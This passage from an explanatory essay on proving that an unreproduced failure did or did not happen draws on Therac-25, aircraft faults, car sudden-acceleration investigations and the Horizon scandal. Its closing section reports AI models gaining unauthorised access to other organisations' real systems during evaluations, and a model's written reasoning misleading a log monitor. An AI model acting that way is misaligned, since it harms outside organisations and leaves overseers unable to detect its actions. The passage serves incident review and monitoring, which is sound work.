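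A further check is to have someone else rebuild the same incident. A second AI builder worked from the records of 11 incidents without seeing the original replications. Overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 incident sessions against 11 of 33, but for only six of the 11 incidents did the two versions agree on whether the incident recurred. Each version had about three sessions per incident, so chance would account for some of the disagreement. Still, a single failed rebuild is weak evidence against a suspected cause.

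Suppose the evaluator rebuilds one of her six unexplained failures, with a matched control in which the stray password opens nothing. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her rebuild contains the original trigger. If it does, and the agent has the failure mode, her runs have a 90% chance of exposing it. Her overall chance of detecting the mode is therefore 45%, and a clean result would lower a 20% chance that the agent has it to about 12%. More runs could raise the 90%, but they wouldn't make the rebuild more likely to contain the trigger.

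### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repeatedly concluded that such overdoses could not happen.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, they nevertheless assumed that a microswitch had briefly failed. The machine used microswitches to check the position of a turntable that moved equipment into the beam. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that AECL's original safety analysis had left out the software and that the investigation looked only at hardware. AECL changed the microswitch arrangement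 and told customers that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But the engineers had never made a faulty switch produce an overdose, so they could not know whether the change prevented one. In ROGUE-AI's terms, they had a control but no working incident condition.

The claim affected the next investigation. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening of the skin after treatment. The hospital staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause and even X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. Seven months after the Hamilton overdose, AECL wrote that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff recorded "cause unknown". Their physicist later explained that they had not believed it was an overdose because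 of the claimed improvement in safety. After a second Yakima patient received an overdose in January 1987, the staff re-examined the first patient and concluded that the machine had caused her injury, an instance of the failure mode that AECL had declared impossible.

In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, felt a burning shock during treatment, and the machine displayed "Malfunction 54". Two AECL engineers tested it for a day but could not reproduce the message. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later, it gave another patient a fatal overdose. The first patient also died, five months after his accident.

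The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked through the events with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. The error appeared only if she did this quickly. When she did, the software could finish reading the prescription before it registered the correction. One part of the program then positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, which require a current about 100 times as strong. Hager needed practice to type fast enough, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him that speed mattered.

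If the engineers typed slowly during their day of tests, more tests of the same kind would not have helped. A thousand runs without an overdose would have shown that overdoses were rare with slow typists, but not how often they happened with experienced operators.

The older Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its hardware circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At a teaching centre in Chicago, the error would trip fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 up to three times a week, and then the machine would run normally for months. For years the centre had treated the trips as a nuisance with no known cause. Frank Borger, a physicist there, at first failed to reproduce the Texas error, but two months later he connected the trips to the arrival of new students, who edited the settings in unusual ways.

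Finding one trigger did not make the Therac-25 safe either. The second Yakima overdose came nine months after Hager's discovery, and Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it was found had not solved the problem. In 1987, AECL announced a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after one dangerously strong pulse. The circuit would work whether a hardware fault or a software error had produced the pulse, so it did not depend on anyone having found every trigger.

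### "No fault found" in aircraft

Aircraft technicians constantly deal with faults they cannot reproduce. *A research study of no fault found (NFF) in the Royal Air Force* (Hockley and Lacey, 2017) defines "no fault found" as a fault that technicians cannot replicate or whose symptoms they cannot trace to a cause.

In *Aircraft Avionic System Maintenance Cannot Duplicate and Retest-Ok Analytical Source Analysis*, Gemas (1983) examined maintenance records from three US Air Force F-16 wings, covering April 1981 to March 1982. Technicians could not duplicate 54% of the reported faults in the fire control system. For two other common categories of electronic fault on the same aircraft, 12% and 6% of faults either could not be duplicated or disappeared on retesting. Part of the difference may be because technicians could not remove the fire control system for bench testing. Since the rates vary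 this much on one aircraft, there is no general background rate for an evaluator to use.

Many of these faults were probably real. Gemas followed 129 cases in which technicians found nothing wrong with a radar unit but later had to repair it. In about half, the next repair came the same day or the day after. He inferred that about half of all no-fault findings were ineffective, but his data don't support this because he selected only cases with a later repair, which can't show how often a unit that passed its tests kept working.

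Hockley and Lacey interviewed more than 70 Royal Air Force maintenance staff about why faults disappear on inspection. Ground tests do not recreate the vibration, temperature and altitude of flight. The staff also thought the records understated the problem. Some technicians wrote "tested satis" instead of reporting that they had found no fault, and others replaced whatever part was in stock and recorded a repair, so some faults listed as resolved were never explained.

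One workshop did better by keeping a database of how often each unit had come back. The same few units kept returning with faults that no test could reproduce, so the staff could identify and quarantine them without knowing what was wrong.

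## Ruling a cause out by elimination and by missing traces

An investigator who can't reproduce a suspected failure may still be able to rule it out by argument. She can use elimination, listing everything that could have caused the incident and excluding causes until only one remains. She then concludes that this cause was responsible and that the suspected failure was not. She can also argue from a missing trace. If the suspected failure would have left evidence, and she searches for it and finds none, she concludes that the failure did not happen.

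| Argument | Premise | How the premise fails |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The list includes the true cause | Nobody thought of it |
| Elimination | The evidence against each excluded cause is sound | A test misses a cause that was there |
| Elimination | A single cause produced the incident | Two causes acted together |
| Missing trace | The failure would have left the trace | Some versions of the failure leave none |
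| Missing trace | The trace lasted until someone looked | A restart, repair or deletion removed it |
| Missing trace | The search covered the right place | Investigators checked other records or parts |

Investigators often combine the two, using missing traces to exclude causes from the list.

How much elimination proves depends on how likely the last cause was at the start. Let $r$ be the probability, before the investigation, that this cause produced the incident, and $u$ the probability that something not on the list did. Each excluded cause $i$ has a starting probability $c_i$ and a chance $m_i$ that the investigator would have wrongly excluded it if it had been responsible. Assuming that she never blames an innocent cause, the probability of the last cause after she has excluded the others is

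$$P(\text{last cause}) = \frac{r}{r + u + \sum_i c_i m_i}.$$

Suppose the evaluator recovers better logs for one of her six unexplained failures. She starts with a 60% probability that the cause was a vague instruction, 25% that it was the bug in the file-moving tool, 5% that it was a stray password and 10% that it was something she hasn't listed. Each of her checks misses a real cause one time in ten. If she excludes the bug and the password, the probability of a vague instruction rises to 82%. If she instead excludes the instruction and the bug, the probability of a stray password rises only to 21%, or 33% with perfect checks. This is because an unlisted cause was twice as likely as the password, and excluding the instruction and the bug doesn't change that ratio.

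### The 1989 study of sudden acceleration

In the 1980s, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had thousands of reports of cars that accelerated hard from a standstill. Typically, the driver had just shifted out of "Park", the brakes seemed to have no effect, and the car hit another car or a fixed object. Pollard and Sussman (1989) reviewed the problem for NHTSA in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, working with a panel of outside experts and concentrating on ten car models.

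The investigators began by stating what evidence they expected each kind of fault to leave. A mechanical failure should be visible afterwards. An intermittent electronic failure might leave very little evidence, but they should be able to reproduce it in the car or on a laboratory bench. Assuming that such a fault can be reproduced is risky. The Therac-25's engineers tried to reproduce a fault and failed because they didn't know which conditions to recreate.

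Such strong acceleration needs a wide-open throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Apart from the driver's foot, only a stuck throttle or a faulty cruise control could hold the valve that far open. Investigators had found many stuck throttles, but the broken or badly fitting part was usually easy to recognise. To test the cruise control, the researchers ran controllers used in the Audi 5000, which had an unusually high complaint rate, in a chamber for several months. They varied the temperature and supply voltage and added radio interference. The interference sometimes triggered the pump that opens the throttle, but never for more than half a second, too short to open it significantly.

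That left the drivers' claim that the brakes had failed. Only a handful of the thousands of cars had physical signs of this, and the researchers found no plausible way for brakes to fail and then recover. They also simulated the worst cruise-control fault in several cars, let it run for two seconds and then applied the brakes. A 1984 Audi 5000 travelled at most 19 feet in total, and a powerful Camaro at most 79 feet. If a car with sound brakes had gone much further than that, either the driver had not braked properly or the cruise control was not to blame. Pollard and Sussman concluded that in most cases with no evident fault, the driver had probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both at once.

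The pedal-error explanation had some support besides elimination. All the measured cars with high complaint rates had pedal layouts that made mistakes easier, although some cars with similar pedals drew few complaints. Complaint rates were also lower for cars retrofitted with a shift lock, which makes the driver press the brake before leaving "Park". But a driver whose foot is already on the brake is also better protected against a faulty throttle, so the lower rates fit either explanation.

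Tomerlin and Vernoy (1990) provided better support a year later in *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles*. They observed 26 pedal errors in static tests, 14 of them typical of unintended acceleration. Elimination is most convincing when it leaves a cause that researchers have seen happen, as they had with pedal error. The 1989 study mostly lacked evidence of a pedal error in each particular incident.

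A later petitioner argued that Pollard and Sussman's list of causes was incomplete. The cruise controls they examined could not engage below a certain speed, typically 25 to 35 mph. But the petition, which NHTSA (2000) reviewed at length, claimed that some faults bypass the control logic and can therefore act in a stationary car. The petitioner also complained that NHTSA had ignored Ford's data on 2,800 sudden accelerations. The first objection is fair as a criticism of the minimum-speed argument, but Pollard and Sussman had not relied on that argument alone. They also short-circuited the controller's output in their tests, and the brakes stopped the cars even in the worst simulated faults.

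The argument therefore depends heavily on the brakes, and more recent critics have concentrated on them. *How Brakes Can Fail During a Sudden Acceleration Incident* (2024) criticizes NHTSA for repeating the 1989 conclusion in every later denial of a driver's petition, even though many drivers were sure they had pressed the brake. Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, also rejects the conclusion for the Audi 5000. If brakes could fail and recover without damage, the elimination would not hold. But the brake fault would have to occur at the same time as a throttle fault that also left no evidence. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless the two faults had a common cause, so critics need evidence of a common cause.

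### Naming a cause without evidence for it

Fire investigators often have to work by elimination because fires destroy so much evidence. NFPA 921, the US National Fire Protection Association's guide to fire investigation, warns against "negative corpus", the practice of ruling out every ignition source found at the scene and then blaming one for which there is no evidence, such as an arsonist's lighter. The guide's 2011 edition rejected this as unscientific because nobody can test such a hypothesis. Investigators may still use elimination to narrow the list, but if the evidence supports no hypothesis, they should classify the cause as undetermined.

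By that standard, Pollard and Sussman could say that pedal error probably caused most of the unexplained accelerations. An investigator with one wrecked car and no physical evidence for or against pedal error should often have written "undetermined".

Courts have a similar option. In 1976 a cargo ship, the *Popi M*, sank in calm weather in the Mediterranean after water entered through a hole in its side. The owners' insurance covered losses caused by perils of the sea, and they blamed a collision with a submerged submarine that nobody had seen. The insurers blamed a worn hull. The trial judge thought a submarine extremely improbable, but he had practically ruled out wear and tear, so he decided for the owners.

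In 1985 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed his decision. Lord Brandon explained that a judge does not have to choose between the parties' theories and can instead find that the party with the burden of proof has not proved its case. He rejected Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth. That rule requires knowing all the relevant facts, and nobody had examined the wreck, which was in deep water. He also thought it contrary to common sense to call an event more likely than not while considering it extremely improbable. In the formula, $r$ was tiny for the submarine, and $u$ included everything that a diver might have found.

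Leaving a cause unproved protects people only if the burden of proof is on the right party. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to British post offices from 1999. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the possible explanations included theft, a mistake at the counter and a software error. The Post Office insisted that the software was reliable, so the subpostmaster who ran the branch had to explain or repay the loss. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided that evidence. Courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting.

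In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams found that some Post Office employees knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

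The wrong default also corrupted the incident record. Each time the Post Office blamed a subpostmaster for a software error, an unexplained shortfall became a resolved case, and Horizon looked more reliable than it was. An AI company that recorded its unexplained failures as user error would likewise build up a record in which its agent rarely appeared to be at fault.

### The 58 crashed Toyotas

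By 2010, NHTSA was again facing complaints of unexplained acceleration, this time in Toyotas. From the 2002 model year, the Toyota Camry used an electronic throttle, in which sensors and a computer replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine. Toyota had recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick, but those defects did not explain most of the complaints. NASA found that more than half of the accelerations owners reported involved a large throttle opening of unknown cause.

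For accelerations that began at low speed, NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) relied on much the same reasoning about brakes as the 1989 study. With normal power assistance, 15 to 44 pounds of force on the brake pedal, which almost any driver can apply, held the test cars still at full throttle. NHTSA therefore treated a claim that the brakes had no effect as a sign that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Complaints alone could hardly have contradicted that reading, because NHTSA counted a driver's report that he had braked and the car had not stopped as evidence that he hadn't braked.

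Event data recorders, which store data from just before a crash, could contradict it. Between March and August 2010, NHTSA inspected 58 crashes that someone had linked to unintended acceleration. Six had no usable recorder data: in five the recorder had stored nothing, and in the sixth the data did not match the crash, probably because a repair shop had replaced the recorder. Another 12 turned out not to be unintended acceleration. In five of those 12, the car had left its lane or the road with little or no acceleration and no sign that the driver was struggling to control a runaway car.

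That left 40 cases. In one, a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and the recorder showed a high, unchanging accelerator reading with the brake on throughout. NHTSA judged that the most likely cause of the other 39 was pedal misapplication, meaning that the driver pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or pressed both. In 29 of those, the recorder showed no braking, and in six it showed braking only in the last second or so. In 35 of the 39, the accelerator reading was steady or rising.

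This is much better evidence than the 1989 study had, because it comes from the incidents themselves. The devices for reading the recorders were prototypes, and some people disputed their accuracy, but NHTSA checked the data against independent instruments on a test track. The floor-mat case is also reassuring, because it shows the recorder could reveal a driver braking against an open throttle.

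The two readings are not equally informative, though. The accelerator reading comes from the pedal's electronic sensors, so a fault that imitated a pressed pedal would presumably look the same in the recorder. The brake reading comes from the switch that turns on the brake lights. It contradicts a driver who remembers braking, but it doesn't show where his foot was instead. If the sensors failed in this way and the driver never reached the brake, the recorder would show the same two readings as it would after a pedal error. NHTSA still needed a reason to think such sensor faults were rare in order to prefer pedal error.

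A recorder also can't show why a driver pressed the wrong pedal. Pollard and Sussman found that a faulty idle control in some Audi 5000s could cause a surge of just under 0.3 g for less than two seconds. They thought this could startle a driver into pressing the accelerator, so that a small electronic fault and a pedal error together caused the crash. In Toyotas, NASA found faults that could open the throttle by less than five degrees without leaving a fault code. NHTSA dismissed these as a safety risk because a driver could hold the car with about 10 pounds of force on the brake, only slightly more than drivers normally use. This reasoning covers a driver who is already braking, but not one who is startled into pressing the wrong pedal. Pollard and Sussman thought surges weaker than the Audi's were less likely to startle anyone, however, so the combination probably explains few of the Toyota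 cases.

The inspections may also provide little evidence about the Camrys from 2002 to 2006, which had the highest complaint rates. NHTSA chose crashes involving cars with a suitable recorder, and it says the newer Camrys had such recorders.

### The fault codes that should have been there

NHTSA and NASA based their argument that sensor faults were rare on a search for the traces such faults would leave. NASA's engineers first listed possible faults. The diagrams in NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* sort these by function and cover the power supply, software, environment and mechanical parts. The team then focused on faults that could open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code in the car's computer.

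A Camry's accelerator pedal has two sensors that each send a voltage to the engine computer. If the voltages do not match properly, the computer stores a fault code, turns on a warning light and limits or closes the throttle. It would take two electrical faults that imitate the signals of a pressed pedal to open the throttle wide without a code. NASA found that this required two unwanted connections, each with a resistance in a narrow range, in a particular arrangement and at the right times. David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois University, had produced one such combination in a laboratory, so the failure was physically possible.

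The narrow range is the basis of the missing-trace argument. If faults like these were occurring in ordinary use, most would have the wrong resistance or happen in the wrong order, and the computer would detect them. Each undetected failure should therefore come with many detected ones, which are near misses. If a share $f$ of the double faults escapes detection, then $N$ undetected failures should be accompanied by about

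$$N\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

detected ones. For example, if one in 100 escapes, there should be 99 fault codes for every silent failure. An investigator can then estimate how often an untraceable failure happens by counting the traceable ones.

NHTSA searched Toyota's warranty records for 3.4 million Camrys and found 404 repair claims with fault codes for the pedal signals. The most relevant code, which the computer stores when the two sensors disagree, appeared 310 times in the older Camrys and 22 times in the newer ones (from the 2007 model year), which had a different type of sensor. If every code came from the suspected kind of fault, and 99 such faults left a code for each silent one (the invented ratio), those counts would imply about three silent failures in the older cars and less than one in the newer ones. NASA counted 408 complaints about the older Camrys and 131 about the newer ones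 that described a large throttle opening with weak or uncertain braking. Silent sensor faults could hardly explain most of those complaints. It is harder to rule out that they explain a few, especially because warranty records omit repairs made after the warranty has expired.

NHTSA also compared how often dealers had replaced electronic parts. The rate was about 0.3% for the Camry's engine computer and 0.2% for the part that moves the throttle. In two earlier investigations of electronic parts that ended in recalls, the rates were around 25%. The Camry's low rates are good evidence against a widespread defect but not against a rare one, because NASA put even the reported accelerations at only about one per 100,000 vehicles a year.

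The few sensor faults that investigators found were roughly consistent with the argument. NASA took apart a pedal from a car named in a complaint and found a tin whisker, a tiny metal filament that can grow from tin plating, connecting the two sensor signals. NHTSA identified four complaints that matched or might have matched this kind of fault. In all four, the computer stored a fault code, the car accelerated jerkily and the driver took it in for repair.

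But further tests showed that a whisker did not always leave the code that investigators were relying on. If the whisker made contact while the car was off, and the driver then started the car with the accelerator partly pressed, the computer stored no code. Disconnecting the battery erased an existing code, which did not come back. In either state, a slow press on the accelerator made the car jump, and the throttle could open fully. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, so one whisker could not produce a runaway car without a second fault.

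The newer sensors were better protected against whiskers, but the first of the two faults could sometimes remain in the car without the computer detecting it. Counting codes would not help with that fault, so NHTSA looked for it directly. It reviewed Toyota's files on 188 reported accelerations in newer Camrys and found no relevant code and no sign of either fault. This is stronger evidence than the warranty count because these cars had reportedly accelerated. NASA took electrical measurements on six cars that had drawn complaints and also found no sign of the unwanted connections. Both checks could find a fault only if it was present when someone examined the car, and an intermittent short might have disappeared by then.

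NHTSA also reviewed Toyota's analyses of 284 engine computers that dealers had returned under warranty. None revealed a way for the pedal signals to short together. This makes a common defect in the engine computer less likely. But the known whiskers had grown in the pedal assembly, and the computers were not selected for a history of unintended acceleration.

The evaluator can also look for near misses. Suppose an agent that uses a stray password damages a file only one time in 20. If stray passwords caused all six unexplained failures, there should have been about 120 such logins, 114 of them harmless. If half of the successful runs have complete logs, she should find about 57 of the harmless logins. Finding none would be strong evidence that stray passwords did not cause all six failures. It would also be fairly strong evidence that they caused none, since she should find nine or ten harmless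 logins for each failure they caused. The argument would fail if the agent used stray passwords only when it was about to do damage.

### Software failures that leave no trace

NASA's other hypothetical failure was a malfunction in the main processor that opened the throttle, kept the engine running normally and stored no fault code. The absence of codes is therefore no evidence against this failure. Looking for near misses might not help either, because a software error may have no milder, detectable version. NASA's engineers therefore had to search the program itself. They used several automated tools and modelled the main throttle functions, but found no path to such a malfunction.

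Nobody could check this from the car after a crash. According to NHTSA, NASA observed that neither the car nor the diagnostic equipment could capture the state of the software before an unintended acceleration. Government rules required fault codes for emissions control but not for every failure that mattered to safety.

Given these gaps, NASA was right to call an electronic cause unlikely while warning that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". NHTSA went a little further, concluding that the throttle system had no flaws that could reasonably be expected to cause the large openings in the complaints. The U.S. Department of Transportation went further again, announcing in a press release that NASA had found no electronic flaws capable of producing those openings. But NASA had described a pair of faults that could produce them, though it lacked evidence that the pair occurred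 on the road. The flat denial by Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was stronger still, and according to IEEE Spectrum he repeated it to the *Washington Post*, adding "Period." NASA's Michael Kirsch told the same newspaper that the study showed an electronic cause was unlikely but could not show it was impossible.

### The critics and the replies

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a vehicle safety consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the agency and NASA had reached their conclusions. NHTSA withheld the detailed warranty data while it considered a request for confidentiality. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), written for the consultancy, tried to replicate the statistics. The complaint matters because how much a missing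 trace shows depends on the records that should have contained it, and outsiders could not properly examine those records.

A lawyer suing Toyota made a different objection. IEEE Spectrum reports his point that owners were still complaining of runaway cars after dealers had fixed the pedals and mats, so something other than those known defects must have caused the new incidents. His argument leaves out pedal error as a possible cause. Cars without electronic throttles were also involved. NHTSA had complaints of unintended acceleration in 75 fatal Toyota incidents, and 22 of those involved cars with a mechanical throttle. NASA found no general rise in complaints when Toyota introduced the electronic system. Complaints rose slightly for some models, fell slightly for others and did not change for the rest. So electronics were probably not the main cause, although a rare electronic fault could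 be hidden among so many other complaints.

NHTSA had also asked the National Academies to study unintended acceleration across the industry. Their 2012 report concluded that NHTSA had been justified in closing its Toyota investigation, given the complaints, the crash recorder data and NASA's work. It also found that NHTSA needed more electronics expertise to oversee modern cars. Neither finding supports LaHood's claim.

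In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard the strongest case against Toyota's software. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007 as she left a highway, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs who had spent far longer with the source code than NASA had, testified that a memory error could stop the software task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open. He said that several of the safeguards depended on the same task and that the car might not store a fault code. NASA had found that the software kept multiple copies of throttle data to protect it, but Barr testified that some critical data had no such protection.

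Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Her side pointed to the skid marks as evidence that she had been trying to stop. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

Barr's testimony weakened the evidence from NASA's software search, because it identified a way the software could leave the throttle open that NASA had not found. It did not show that this had caused other accelerations, or estimate how often it might. Even in Bookout's case, the plaintiffs had no recording of the software failing. They argued from the skid marks, the lack of a mechanical fault and a demonstrated weakness in the program, while Toyota argued from the lack of an electronic trace and the known frequency of pedal errors. Both sides argued by elimination, and the car had not stored the data that could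 have settled the question.

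## Whether the failure would have entered the record

Everyone in the Bookout case knew that a car had crashed, but with many other failures, nobody learns that something went wrong. An incident record contains only the failures that got through five steps. The failure must have an effect that someone could see. A person or a monitor must notice the effect, and then report or log it. The report or log entry must survive until somebody reviews it, and the reviewer must recognise what it describes. The detection probability is the chance that a failure gets through all five steps.

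Suppose the evaluator's agent has used a stray password on 100 occasions while working for customers. With invented figures for each step, the occasions would thin out like this:

| Step | Chance of passing it | Occasions left |
|---|---|---|
| The failure has a visible effect | 60% | 60 |
| Someone or something notices | 70% | 42 |
| They report or log it | 80% | 34 |
| The record survives until the review | 90% | 30 |
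| The reviewer recognises it | 75% | 23 |

Each percentage applies only to the occasions that passed the step before. No step looks especially weak, but together they keep 77 of the 100 occasions out of her findings, and any upper bound she calculates has to allow for those. Even a reviewer who never missed anything would raise the number found only from 23 to 30, because the other 70 occasions left no record to read.

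A failure mode that recurs has several chances to enter the record. If the misses were independent, ten occurrences would have a 92% chance of producing at least one recognised record. But if all ten happened at a customer that keeps no logs, all ten would be missed.

### One weakness at several steps

The multiplication works only if the percentages describe the suspected failure mode. The evaluator is more likely to take them from ordinary failures, since those are the ones she has data on. Suppose the mode also damages the agent's logs half the times it occurs. When it does, a monitor that reads the logs notices half as often (35%), a report becomes much less likely (20%), and the reviewer has little evidence to work with (25%). The chance of getting through all five steps is then about 1%. Averaging this with the 23% for the undamaged half gives 12%, so her original figure was almost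 double what it should have been. If she had known about the damage but corrected only the logging step, she would have got 14%, still too high.

A shared weakness can also make the product too low. If the same 20% of occurrences fail at all five steps and the rest fail at none, each step measured separately works 80% of the time, and multiplying the five figures gives 33%. The true figure is 80%, because the multiplication counts the same failures five times. The evaluator can avoid both errors by multiplying the steps separately for damaged and undamaged logs and then averaging the results.

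A backup monitor helps only if it catches failures that the first monitor misses. Two monitors that each catch 70% of failures would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, but only 70% if they missed the same failures.

### What goes unreported

Automated monitors miss a fair number of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. If the monitors missed all of those, they caught at most 62% of recorded incidents, and an even smaller share of all incidents if some were never recorded.

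Users are a good backup for detecting when a cloud service slows down or stops, because they notice quickly. But a customer has no reason to complain when an agent quietly reads their file. Sidhu and colleagues add that the companies running an AI system may be unable to detect some incidents at all, especially those with diffuse effects, and that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. The lack of such a system matters because the missing-trace argument relies on counting near misses. The evaluator can't expect anyone to report a harmless login, so she has to find it in the logs herself.

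In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. It examined whether the camera-based system failed to detect that glare or something in the air had degraded its view, and so failed to warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed this stage in March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. But Tesla had told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with the system engaged. NHTSA believed that this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period.

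Nine is therefore a minimum, and the summary doesn't estimate how many crashes are missing. Manufacturers have to report certain crashes that happen while a driver-assistance system is on or just after it was on. The labelling problem probably affected both these reports and the company's later answers to the regulator, because a company that can't tell which crashes qualify may miss some both times. The car's own warnings can't be relied on to identify the missing crashes, because the suspected defect is that the warnings come too late or not at all. Despite the small count, NHTSA moved the case up to an engineering analysis, the next stage of investigation.

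Two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, also pointed out in a letter to NHTSA, published in June by Senator Markey's office (2026), that Tesla's published safety statistics rely on data the cars transmit automatically, and that a severe crash can disable the transmitter. The letter is advocacy, and its claim that this has happened in several fatal crashes relies on an outside critic of Tesla. However, it also cites Tesla's own safety report, which acknowledges that damage to a car's communication systems may affect what the company captures. A violent crash could both destroy the transmitter and kill the driver who might have complained. But police and journalists pay more attention to fatal crashes, so a crash missed by one channel may well be reported through another. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes in PE24031 from mandatory reports or the press.

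Definitions also keep events out of a record. According to the letter, Tesla counts a crash in its statistics only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver took control ten seconds before a crash, NHTSA would count it and Tesla would not. Former Tesla workers who labelled video from the cars described near misses with children, which NHTSA's crash data do not cover.

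### Checks that never ran

A monitor or test can also report no failures because it did not run. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automated gate that decided whether new versions of a detection system could be released. On one run, the gate finished in 48 seconds and passed, although one group of tests had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight. Nobody had initialised a database that some of the tests read, so those tests ended in errors and the software marked them "unavailable". The gate counted violations only among tests that had produced a result, so the first group, which had no results, passed. The problem continued for about two weeks.

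The only sign of trouble was the short running time, which looked like good performance. The repaired gate compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and it has a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. It immediately failed on the same six of eight. Jeon recommends testing any such gate with an input on which every case fails, because a rule that only counts violations will pass a run that checked nothing.

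Even the repaired gate shows only that the checks ran, and a check that runs may be nearly useless. One detector in the same system was triggering by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points, and from outside it looked the same as one with a comfortable margin. Jeon collected eight more cases of the same kind of mistake, including one that Jeon made while writing the paper. But Jeon was looking for them and didn't count the projects without the mistake, so the cases can't show how common it is.

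The evaluator can fix this by reporting coverage next to every count. If she can read the login records for only half of her 20,000 runs, her result is "no stray passwords in 10,000 runs, and no finding for the other 10,000". An ordinary program, rather than a language model, should produce those numbers. When Min and colleagues had language models state separately what a question covered and what the evidence covered, the models' errors most often began in their description of the evidence.

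### Searching old logs after the 2026 incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic began checking its own logs for similar cases that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and by the next day staff had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems.

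The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months. The failure was at the last step, reviewing the records. Anthropic acknowledges that it and the partner that built the evaluations could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

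In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's account indicates that the case was not among the 141,000 transcripts it had originally scanned. The company had relied on an AI agent for the first search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found the fourth case when they scanned it. SecurityWeek likewise describes a separate batch that the first review had missed. Infosecurity Magazine, which dates the announcement to September 9, reported that the case was "initially missed" by the search tool Anthropic had used to scan the 141,000 transcripts, which could be read to mean that the case was among them.

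The fourth case was therefore the kind of incident Anthropic had asked about, but it was not in the transcripts Anthropic had searched. Even a perfect reader of those 141,000 transcripts would have missed it, so it is not evidence of how well the first search recognised incidents in the files it covered. It does show that Anthropic's July statement that the earliest incidents dated to April was true only of those files.

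Anthropic then ran a much wider search over about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

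This is far better evidence than the July search provided, but milder cases may exist. The second stage would not have read any incident in the 98% of transcripts that the first stage set aside. The search also covered only Anthropic's own files. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not yet assessed it.

The second-stage reader was a language model, and a model's written reasoning can mislead such a monitor. Anthropic tested this with a separate monitor that reads logs after the event. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, the reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had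 not noticed and described the harm it had done. A search would therefore work better if it read the transcripts both with and without the reasoning. Anthropic's wide search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, so misleading reasoning did not prevent detection in the one case we can check.

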